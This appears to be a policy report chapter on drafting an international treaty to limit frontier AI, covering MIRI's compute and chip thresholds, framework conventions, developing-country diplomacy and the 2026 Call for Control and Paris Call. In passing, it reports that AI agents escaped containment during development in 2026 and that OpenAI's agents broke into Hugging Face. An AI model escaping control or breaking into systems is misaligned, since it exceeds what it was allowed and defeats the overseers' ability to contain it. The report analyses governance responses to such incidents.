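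The United States and China would lead as the first two members of an Executive Council, which could add others. The council could act only unanimously, and any member could veto decisions of the technical body that would run the agreement day to day. That body's director could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

The draft sets its limits by the number of computing operations used in training:

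| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report beforehand; inspectors from the United States and China must both approve in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement, above 10²³ | Banned |

The ban would start at a tenth of the training computation at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The researchers counted 50 to 100 models above the ban's threshold by mid-2025. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit computation instead.

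The rule on chips supports the rule on training. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be moved within 120 days to a declared site open to inspectors. A secret project on a cluster within that limit would be very slow, because 16 H100s running nonstop need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

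That protection weakens as methods improve. The researchers cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, 16 hidden chips could train a model in under three months that matches one trained today with 10²⁴ operations. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods, which is its most controversial provision. To check on research, governments would interview scientists, protect whistleblowers and rely on their own intelligence agencies. The researchers argue that this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments that found a forbidden project could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupt it.

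Each article comes with precedents. The cap on training follows the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The chip register follows the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which five powers listed their warships and agreed to scrap some. Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips but could not easily join a treaty with China, so the researchers point to the arrangement under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites.

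Scher and colleagues say that precedent shows such rules are possible, but not that they would work. Some of their examples need more caution. The 1974 treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two governments had negotiated new verification measures. The draft borrows surprise "challenge inspections" from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no government is known to have requested one since that convention took effect in 1997. The commentary also says the Executive Council emulates the "Board of Governors" of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that board belongs to the IAEA and had 23 seats when states created it.

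A second MIRI version is closer to that model. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's leaders, proposes a council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, which would decide most matters by majority vote. Most governments would find that fairer, but 13 states could outvote the two whose companies the treaty restrains. The question of who should decide remains open, and a penholder would have to choose between the two versions or find a compromise.

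### The framework convention

Villalobos and Maas (2024) consider a different route, a framework convention with protocols added later. A government could join it without accepting a numerical limit it might regret a year later.

The ozone treaties are a hopeful precedent for adding binding limits to an initial agreement. The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained no binding cuts, but the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. The climate treaties are a discouraging precedent, because the 1992 convention led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the United States never ratified it. The ozone talks covered a single group of chemicals, and manufacturers were close to having substitutes. Frontier AI has neither advantage, and even a two-year delay would be long when models change every few months.

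The two designs are closer than they first appear. Scher and colleagues concede that there is no political will for their full agreement, and they add a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building. A framework convention could contain those first stages and leave MIRI's articles on chips and training for a later protocol.

### How an outside draft reaches the table

Organizations outside government have drafted treaties before. The International Committee of the Red Cross, a private Swiss association with a humanitarian mandate from states, prepared the drafts of the 1949 Geneva Conventions, and the Swiss government called the conference that adopted them.

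The campaign for a treaty on prison inspections is a closer parallel for MIRI, which has no mandate. In the 1970s a Swiss banker, Jean-Jacques Gautier, proposed letting international inspectors visit any place of detention to prevent torture. His committee and the International Commission of Jurists, an NGO, turned the idea into a draft treaty, which Costa Rica submitted to the UN in 1980. It stalled there, and the same groups took a version to the Council of Europe, which adopted a convention in 1987. The UN adopted its own only in 2002, after negotiators had added national inspectors to the international ones.

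Lawyers, scientists and campaigners wrote a model treaty against nuclear weapons, which Costa Rica circulated as a UN document in 1997. No forum took it up, because the nuclear powers did not want such a treaty. When other states negotiated a ban in 2017, they worked from a draft by the conference's president.

An outside draft therefore needs a government to sponsor it and a forum with a mandate to discuss it, and even then diplomats will rewrite it. MIRI's draft has neither a sponsor nor a forum, and it may struggle to find a sponsor because a third country that proposed it would be asking to hand control to the United States and China. The framework convention is better placed because Singapore's foreign minister has proposed one, although there is no sign that he took the idea from Villalobos and Maas.

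### Red lines and weapons campaigners

Most civil society groups have called for a treaty and left the drafting to others. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures and over 70 organisations issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026. Maria Ressa, now co-chair of the UN scientific panel, announced it at the General Assembly. The call gave examples of red lines but no treaty articles, and its deadline will pass with no negotiations under way.

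A statement the following month went further, seeking a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories as politically far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Such broad support helps in a legislature but is less useful to a treaty drafter, because the signatories agreed on a single sentence.

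The scientists' letter of 13 October 2026 is easier to turn into treaty clauses. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that the signatories, from 34 countries, want developers to isolate advanced models from outside networks at first. They also want an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures. His objection may do little to weaken the case for containment rules, since they would also help against poor engineering.

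Weapons campaigners have experience of treaty conferences, which the AI scientists lack. The campaign against landmines wrote its own draft ban in the 1990s. Austria then produced the text that governments used, Canada sponsored the process, and 122 states signed in December 1997. In the talks on autonomous weapons, Stop Killer Robots has published elements for a treaty, and its members track which governments support one. In July 2026, Nobel laureates meeting in Rome extended the campaign to AI in nuclear decisions (Diaz-Maurin 2026, *AI for peace*).

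However, their usual strategy fits frontier AI badly. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, but campaigners could still claim success because the stigma against landmines reduced their use and trade even among some states outside the treaty. Training a frontier model carries no such stigma, so campaigners could not leave out the two major AI powers, the United States and China.

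### Objections

No one elected these authors or asked them to write, and MIRI's researchers acknowledge in their companion text that "we are not policymakers and we are not well-versed in international law". But a draft binds nobody until governments adopt it, so its authors need a mandate only if they want a say in the negotiations. The first drafters of the IAEA's statute had little authority from the states they wrote for, and those states later amended the text. Outsiders cannot decide how much economic growth or military advantage a country should give up, and MIRI's thresholds involve such decisions.

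Funding is also a fair concern. MIRI's past donors include Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and the foundation then called Open Philanthropy, whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, also invested in the company. The draft seems unlikely to serve those investments, since it would stop Anthropic from training its next model. The dialogues' partner in Beijing was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which has government backing, and their Chinese signatories work at institutions that depend on the state. Bengio's roles raise a milder problem. He chairs the report that avoids policy advice but signs letters that give it, so a government that dislikes the letters can use them to dismiss the report.

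The hardest objection to answer is that most governments want much less than these treaty texts would require. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* found that, in written submissions to the UN's AI dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. According to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, Trump wrote during Xi's visit in September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

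Scher and colleagues reply that leaders would act if they understood the risk, and that a text should be ready when they do. Opinion moved in 2026. More than 20 leaders asked for mandatory testing, and on 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities until safeguards catch up (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). But neither those leaders nor OpenAI has endorsed a ban at 10²⁴ operations or restrictions on research. Negotiators who want a milder agreement are likely to take clauses from MIRI's draft.

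### What outsiders could draft

The scientists have strong technical capacity, though they see unreleased models only when a company or government lets them. Their legitimacy is weak, and apart from the Red Cross none of these groups has a mandate from states. The dialogues are more neutral than any single government because Chinese and Western scientists sign the same text. MIRI, an American organisation with a firm position, is less neutral. The scientists reach the major AI powers through well-connected individuals who cannot commit either government.

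Scientists and civil society could write clauses for a penholder to use, covering definitions of red lines, containment standards, a chip register and alternative thresholds with the reasoning behind each. The dialogues could also test disputed wording between Chinese and American experts before diplomats see it. A government would then have to put the text forward under its own name. Singapore or another sponsor of a framework convention would be the natural choice.

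## India, Brazil and African states in 2026

Most states that would have to accept a frontier-AI treaty are developing countries, and several of them became more active in AI diplomacy in 2026. India hosted the fourth global AI summit, the first in a developing country, and produced a declaration that both major AI powers signed. Kenya and South Africa joined the Call for Control. These governments mainly want more access to AI, but a treaty would restrict part of it, so a drafter would have to fit both aims into one text.

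### An extra day in New Delhi

India planned to publish the summit declaration on Friday, 20 February, but that day its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, postponed it to Saturday to gather more signatures. eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026) reports that more than 70 countries had signed and that he hoped to pass 80.

The Spanish news agency EFE, relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 (2026), reported that twelve unnamed countries refused to sign on Friday until the final text described its guidelines as "voluntary" and non-binding, and that this change also brought the United States back. Earlier drafts contradict this timing. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) reproduces a draft that EU governments received on 10 February, which already uses the word "voluntary" ten times, as often as the final text does.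 A Council note from three days later contains the wording the EU meant to endorse, and the final version differs from it only in spelling and grammar. Delegates in New Delhi therefore seem to have spent the extra day collecting signatures.

If American officials obtained the voluntary wording in earlier talks, it may still explain why Washington signed after refusing to sign the Paris summit's statement a year before. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) notes that a planned "AI Safety Commons" became the "Trusted AI Commons", which is one hint of earlier bargaining.

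India initially announced 88 signatories to the New Delhi Declaration (86 countries and two international organisations). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within three days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) also includes Colombia, for a total of 90 states, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Russia and Ukraine are both on it, as are Iran and Israel. Only 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration.

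### What the signatories accepted

The declaration's signatories "recognize the importance" of making AI resources more affordable. They also "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for spreading those resources and supporting local innovation. The declaration specifies no budget, amount of computing power or deadline. It doesn't include the chips at "fair prices" for poor countries that Antena 3 reported.

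The Trusted AI Commons is the main shared safety resource, a platform for pooling tools, benchmarks and good practice. No government has to contribute to it or use it, but it could be useful to a treaty's technical staff, because countries without their own testers need somewhere to find reliable tests.

The words "risk", "safety" and "frontier" do not appear in the declaration, a sharp change from Bletchley. CEPA's *AI Summitry Growth Beats Safety* points out the absence of the first two. On dangers, the signatories agreed only that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". AI companies made separate voluntary commitments at the summit, on sharing data about how people use AI and on testing models in under-represented languages. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, found no overt mention in them of the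 earlier summits' work on risk. Yet in the same week OpenAI's Sam Altman called for an international body modelled on the IAEA, according to Newswav's *Can India become the third pole in global AI dominance?*

*The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, blames the large number of parties for language that was "broad and generic". The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more positive. He called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and urged governments to build binding ones on them, according to eNCA's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) infers from the American signature that Washington may support voluntary cooperation. That seems right, but support for voluntary cooperation is little help to someone drafting binding limits.

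### India as penholder

India showed that it can settle a text early and get nearly half of the UN's members to sign it. Its record in treaty-making goes back to at least 1956, when its formula for the IAEA's Board of Governors resolved the hardest dispute in the negotiations over the agency's statute.

India's record on nuclear weapons treaties is more worrying for a drafter. In 1996 India blocked consensus on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, partly because it set no date for the existing nuclear powers to disarm. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty anyway, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and India, one of them, has not signed. India would probably object in the same way to an AI treaty that locked in the current ranking of countries.

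India is closer to the United States than to China. On the day the declaration was due, it joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group (The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*). It also signed a statement with the United States promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". Perrigo calls China India's "strategic adversary" and describes it as all but absent from the New Delhi summit, though the summit fell in the week of the Chinese New Year. Indian and Chinese soldiers died in a border clash in 2020, and relations began to recover only in late 2024. India stayed out of China's WAICO, but China still signed the declaration and both countries belong to BRICS, so their rivalry doesn't rule out India as a drafter.

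India's technical capacity is growing from a low base. By late 2025 the government's IndiaAI programme had made about 38,000 AI processors available at subsidised prices, far fewer than the largest American companies own. No Indian company builds frontier models. India announced a safety institute in January 2025 and organised it as a network of universities and research centres. Unlike Britain's institute, it has no record of testing unreleased frontier models.

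India's priorities are probably a greater obstacle. Modi co-hosted the Paris summit in February 2025, where he called for "governance and standards" to manage risks (The Wire's *Paris AI Summit India Urges Global Standards*). India's own AI guidelines, published that November, list "innovation over restraint" as one of seven principles. After the New Delhi summit, the ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, told NDTV that democratising AI had been a major focus of the negotiations (*We Democratised AI*).

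India did not join the leaders who launched the Call for Control in September, though others could still sign it. The call demanded mandatory testing, and India had just presided over a declaration that did not contain the word "risk", so signing would have required a change of position. India could still change its position, as it did between the Paris and New Delhi summits.

The summit also left India with no continuing role. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) attributes the series' limited long-term effect to host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat. Switzerland now sets the agenda, and there are no permanent staff to develop the New Delhi text further.

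### Brazil

The strongest evidence that Brazil could lead the drafting comes from BRICS, a group named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) lists six more members, including Egypt, Ethiopia and Indonesia. Brazil chaired the group's July 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro, where the leaders issued a separate statement on AI governance, calling for a central role for the UN, attention to developing countries' needs and respect for national sovereignty. The statement is not binding and set no limits on AI models, but Brazil got India and China to agree on who should govern AI, which few governments have done.

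Brazil's diplomats know AI weapons well. Ambassador Flávio Damico chaired the UN expert group on autonomous weapons in 2022 and 2023. Brazil also joined the seven-state proposal of November 2026 to open negotiations on these weapons, so it is willing to restrict a military technology, though it did not help launch the Call for Control. Its Senate has passed a risk-based AI bill, but the country has no institute in the testing network.

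Brazil's access to Washington is unreliable. In July 2025 President Trump threatened extra tariffs on countries that supported BRICS policies, and days later announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, partly over the prosecution of his ally Jair Bolsonaro. He exempted some foods in November. In 1956 Brazil could chair both the IAEA conference and the Preparatory Commission because it was on good terms with the United States and acceptable to the Soviet Union. To play a similar role today, it would need to repair its relationship with the United States.

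### Kenya, South Africa and the African Union

The four states took different routes through the initiatives of the past two years:

| State | New Delhi declaration | Call for Control, first signatories | WAICO | Safety institutes' network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | No | No | No |
| Brazil | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Africa | No | Yes | Yes | No |

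Kenya has joined all four. Its testers work with the Americans in the network, and its diplomats work with the Chinese in WAICO. Although it played a small part in the joint tests, it could be a useful channel between these two groups, which have no formal link. Nairobi is also the headquarters of the UN's environment programme, so it has interpreters, security staff and missions from most countries. Kenya's weakness is that it needs technology and finance from both powers, so it may hesitate to oppose either one.

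South Africa has more experience with difficult treaties. It built nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and let the IAEA verify that they were gone. At the 1995 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its proposals helped persuade other developing states to extend the treaty indefinitely. A South African, Precious Matsoso, co-chaired the talks on the World Health Organization's pandemic agreement, which governments adopted in May 2025 after more than three years of negotiation. But South Africa's relations with Washington are worse than Brazil's. After boycotting the G20 summit in Johannesburg, Trump said he would not invite South Africa to the next one.

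The African Union, which has 55 member states, endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024. The strategy runs to 2030 and concentrates on skills, data, infrastructure and national laws. It was written for development, and frontier models are a small part of it. The Union signed the Paris statement in 2025, according to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), but it is not on the New Delhi list. That list includes only 12 African states, and Nigeria and South Africa are not among them. The declaration's broad support thus came more from Asia and Europe than from Africa.

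### Why legitimacy depends on these states

In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI examined seven prominent governance initiatives outside the UN. The G7 countries belonged to all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, belonged to none. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) argues that in New Delhi, countries from Africa, Latin America and Asia shaped the tone for the first time, "if not yet the substance".

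India, Brazil and the African states belong to the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN. It has more than 130 members, enough for a two-thirds majority in the General Assembly if they vote together. A treaty mandate would be hard to pass if the bloc opposed it.

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that broad participation is needed. He told Perrigo that so few countries build frontier systems that "you don't really need much of the rest of the world to weigh in". He is right at present about limits on the largest training runs. But computing power is spreading. India expects more than $200 billion in investment over two years, much of it for data centres, and a company facing limits at home could train its models in a state outside the treaty. People already run open-weight models around the world. Drafters could start with few parties, as long as others have a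 reason to join before their absence becomes important.

### The price of broad membership

Developing countries would ask for computing power, access to models and training. African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. The Call for Control, which the presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed, asks more modestly that countries in all regions have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". It also warns against widening the gap in access to AI's benefits.

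The ozone treaties are the best precedent for such a trade. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply with its cuts, but China and India still stayed out. In 1990 the parties created a fund to pay for the switch to safer chemicals, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if other large countries joined. The fund helped bring in China in 1991 and India in 1992.

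Tying AI safety limits to a full settlement on benefits would risk the kind of delay that has held up the pandemic agreement. That agreement would require companies to provide part of their vaccine production in an emergency in exchange for samples of new viruses. Governments couldn't settle the details in time, so they adopted the agreement in 2025 without the annex that would contain them and gave themselves another year to negotiate it. No country can sign the agreement until the annex is finished.

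Some benefits are also safer to share than others. Training testers in Nairobi or São Paulo makes a treaty easier to enforce without spreading dangerous capabilities. Access to a model through its developer's servers is fairly safe, because the developer can watch for misuse and stop it. Downloadable weights are riskier, because nobody can take them back. Chips fall between the two. A treaty could supply them on condition that they stay in declared data centres open to inspection, much as the IAEA applied safeguards to countries that took its help. India's Homi Bhabha objected to those safeguards in 1956, and his successors might object to similar terms for chips.

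Developing countries can get help with AI without signing a safety treaty, which weakens their incentive to sign one. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, rejected global governance of AI outright, but announced American export finance and a Tech Prosperity Corps of volunteers for countries that buy American technology. China offers training places through WAICO. But access to foreign AI can be withdrawn, as it was in June, when Washington cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models. A treaty could make access more secure by allowing a cutoff only for a proven breach and after notice. This would cost little money, but the United States would have to limit its own export powers, which this administration is unlikely to accept.

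I think a narrow trade with developing countries would help a safety agreement, but including funds for data centres in the first text would slow it. Drafters could start with testing capacity and guaranteed access and leave those funds to a later protocol. Developing countries would have reason to distrust the delay, because rich countries promised $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020 and reached that sum only in 2022. A first payment when the agreement is signed would be more convincing to them than a promise.

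### What these states could draft

India, Brazil, South Africa and Kenya cannot test frontier models as well as Britain or China can, so none of them should write the technical annex. Together they would bring more legitimacy to the drafting than any Western group, but they could speak for other countries only with a mandate from the UN General Assembly or the African Union. India has the best access to Washington and a workable relationship with Beijing, but it belongs to an American supply-chain group and favors wider access to AI over restrictions. Brazil and South Africa have better records than India on binding limits but poorer relations with the Trump administration. Kenya is the least tied to either the United States or China.

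India and Brazil should be in the drafting group, as they were for the IAEA, and could write the articles on access and benefits. A South African or Brazilian could co-chair the negotiations with a diplomat from a country Washington trusts. Kenya could host training for the officials who would apply the annex. Other drafters should write the limits on frontier models, because India's record in 2026 suggests that it would get wide agreement by leaving them out.

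## France, Canada, Norway and Finland in 2026: declarations by middle powers

The leaders of Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control, which the presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed. Seven weeks later, France brought together a different group for the Paris Call. Canada signed both texts and suggested a new international board. These four countries have no mandate to write rules for frontier AI, but in 2026 they got other governments and some of the leading AI companies to sign non-binding wording on keeping it under control.

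### The Paris summit of February 2025

France's first attempt barely dealt with frontier AI. President Emmanuel Macron co-hosted the third global AI summit with India in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and moved its focus from safety to investment, jobs and energy. According to Aktuálně.cz, he announced €109 billion of AI investment in France, and Commission President von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion for the EU.

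The closing statement matched that agenda. The extract published by CNW (2025) includes an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. The signatories also saw a need for "a global reflection" covering safety, sustainable development, innovation and international law. This wording did not commit them to anything on the most capable models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity.

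Canada, Finland, France and Norway signed the Paris summit declaration, as did China and India, according to the official list from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). Press counts vary from 58 countries in The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) to 61 in the Czech report, perhaps because some governments joined late.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. Computing's *UK and US decline to back AI pact* quotes Vice President Vance's warning that overregulation would deter innovators. But the statement regulated nothing, so its vocabulary probably mattered more. Its title promised "inclusive and sustainable" AI when the Trump administration was cutting American programmes on diversity and climate. A year later the United States signed India's declaration, which was just as voluntary, so wording that other governments readily accept can evidently lose American support.

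### From Davos to Évian

On 20 January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the old international order had broken down and would not return. He argued that middle powers had to act together or the great powers would decide matters without them. He favoured different coalitions for different problems. On AI, he wanted like-minded democracies to cooperate to reduce their dependence, so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning the two great powers and the largest cloud-computing companies. A coalition of democracies would exclude China.

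France held the 2026 presidency of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. The G7's digital ministers met to prepare for the leaders' summit at Évian on 15–17 June, according to the French Ministry of the Economy's *Présidence française du G7* (2026). While visiting Macron in Paris the week before the summit, Carney announced a General Security of Information Agreement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). Such agreements set the rules for exchanging classified material. Testers would need one before they could share, for example, details of how a model attacks a network.

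Political leaders met the heads of AI companies at Évian on 17 June. The meeting produced no commitments comparable to those of November, but ABC Color describes the Paris meeting as its continuation. France could not have gone much further through the G7, which works by consensus and includes the United States but not China. The G7 presidency also passes to Washington in 2027, so Macron needed another format if he wanted the work to continue.

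### The "technology stability" board

In September, Carney spoke to other leaders about his idea for a "technology stability" board to regulate AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, Canadian Press). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, then met his foreign counterparts. Little else about the board or the meeting has become public.

The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. If he had that body in mind, the idea is more practical than it sounds. The G20 created the board in 2009, after the financial crisis, and it brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and the EU, including the United States and China. It has no founding treaty and cannot bind its members. They agree on standards, write them into their own laws and review one another's progress. Each year the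 board publishes a list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital.

An AI version of the financial board could publish a yearly list of the most capable models, and national regulators could require stricter tests of their developers. It could start without any country ratifying it, which is an advantage because the Council of Europe's convention has received one ratification in two years. But the financial board relies on regulators who already had legal power over banks. Few governments have comparable power over AI developers, and Congress has passed no general AI law in the United States, where most of the leading developers are. Such a board would be more useful for carrying out an agreement than for replacing one.

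Solomon sounded less ambitious than his prime minister. When reporters asked on 23 September whether Canada was leading the international effort, he pointed to domestic legislation, including proposed rules for chatbots. He did claim a "very leading" role for Canada's $150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI. A government that wanted to lead the drafting would probably have answered the question directly.

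### The Call for Control

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched their appeal on 21 September, at the start of the General Assembly's high-level week. Støre had been calling foreign colleagues for at least several days. He told Digi.no that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made (*KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026).

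The text that the President of the Republic of Finland published is about a page long. It contains three requests, each to a different group:

- Companies should adopt open safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and outside evaluators who get enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help every region obtain trusted evaluation.
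- UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The leaders called for "mandatory" testing, but they addressed the request to companies and did not promise to pass laws requiring it. They also asked only for tests before release, which would come too late if an agent escaped during development, as the 2026 agents did.

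Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews. The leaders' phrase, "enable verification", is looser and could mean a body of inspectors like the IAEA's, or only a place where governments exchange the results of their own checks. The power to convene states is the more original idea. It would need an agreed threshold, someone obliged to report that a model had crossed it, and a rule for who calls the meeting. Hindustan Times notes that the leaders specified no thresholds and created no agency.

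Britain's test of Claude Mythos Preview shows what such a trigger might do. If the threshold had been completion of the 32-step simulated attack on a company network, states would have met to discuss the British results in April 2026, about three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They would have had a warning but no agreed response, because the Call gives the institution no power to restrict a model. Even so, governments would have discussed escaped agents before any had escaped, which they did not do in practice.

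Twenty states and von der Leyen signed the Call at its launch. The list has 22 names because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Eleven of the states are in Europe, and the others include Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The launch signatories included no Latin American country and no permanent member of the Security Council. The list stayed open, and reports differ on whether France and Austria, which are not on the official launch list, joined later. France's own declaration in November cites the Call as groundwork, which suggests approval but doesn't prove that France signed.

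Guterres expressed support on the day of the launch, in a message quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). His support helps a little, because UN staff would have to prepare any study of the institution.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, the Berlin group that had sought to take part in the Strasbourg drafting, thought the leaders had chosen the wrong remedy. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he said governments were losing control of companies, not of a technology, and that a global agreement would take years. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce existing law on AI and computer intrusion, with prison terms or fines in the billions. He is right that enforcement would be faster. It would also help drafters, because a few court cases would show what counts as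 negligence in containing an agent. But European and American prosecutors could do little about a developer in a country that chose not to act, so enforcement and a global agreement would complement each other.

### The Paris Call

About 50 people took part in Macron's meeting on 9 November, in Paris or by video. According to the Élysée, as relayed by ABC Color, they included leaders from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The US Treasury Secretary and Bengio also took part, along with representatives of the UN and the OECD and executives from seven companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei. Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments "from everyone", as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). That was an exaggeration, since the United States did not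 sign.

The signatories grouped their commitments under three headings. The first is a common evaluation framework that would draw on the safety institutes' network and cover risk management. A shared public repository would hold the published results.

Under the heading of responsibility, the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This is the strongest phrase in the declaration, but its effect depends on where a company is. The AI Act supplies the standards in the EU, but the commitment has no effect where a government has not set or recognised any. Developers also agreed to disclose their models' known risks and to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". A company could argue that its present arrangements already satisfy this wording.

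Two other passages on developers are more useful to a treaty drafter. In one, developers agreed to keep mechanisms for shutting down their models "including during training and internal use", which covers the stage at which the 2026 incidents happened. In the other, they acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", a way of editing an open-weight model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and Mistral, which publishes them, both signed. The developers did not promise to prevent abliteration, and the sentence acknowledging its danger also protects the benefits of open models.

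Under the last heading, on warnings, the signatories saw value in classifying incidents the same way and sharing information about "AI control incidents" and early signs of serious harm. They will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Governments made a firmer promise to whistleblowers, who are to have confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

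Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the Élysée's communiqué contains no timetable or system of sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with everything in the statement but that voluntary standards had already failed. Without regulators to follow up, he said, "it will never work". Some of the commitments are specific enough for outsiders to check. By mid-2027, for example, anyone will be able to see whether the public repository exists.

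#### Who signed the Paris Call

Official copies of the declaration list different participants. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups (LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri, a French foreign policy institute). Canada's page describes the list as open and still changing. The later Dutch list on Government.nl adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI and all four civil society groups.

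The copies also differ in wording. The French and Dutch copies include "verification" among the areas where the participants want immediate results. Canada's copy, first posted about an hour before the one in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), leaves the word out. Canada probably published a slightly earlier draft. The difference matters little in a voluntary text, but in a treaty it could start a long dispute, which is why treaties name one government or organisation to keep the authentic version.

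According to the Dutch list, every government whose leader attended the meeting signed. Countries missing from the list, such as Germany, Australia and Singapore, may therefore not have been invited. BetaKit points out that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. No Chinese developer signed either.

### The two texts compared

| | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
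|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 20 states and the Commission President at launch | Nine states on the Dutch list; ten companies and four civil society groups on the Canadian one |
| Testing by outsiders | Mandatory before release | "As appropriate", within existing practices |
| Training and internal use | Not mentioned | Developers keep a means of shutdown |
| Incidents | Governments share reports | Governments and companies align their reporting and may create a mechanism |
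| New institution | UN members explore one | None |
| Liability and whistleblowers | Not mentioned | Governments see a need for clear liability and promise confidential channels |

The two lists of states cover 24 countries, but only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway are on both. That total is misleading because the 15 countries that signed only the Call for Control have said nothing about the Paris commitments, and Britain and Japan have not accepted the call for an institution. Libnanews reports that after the Paris meeting Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could oversee models in different ways. She would probably resist a strong central body.

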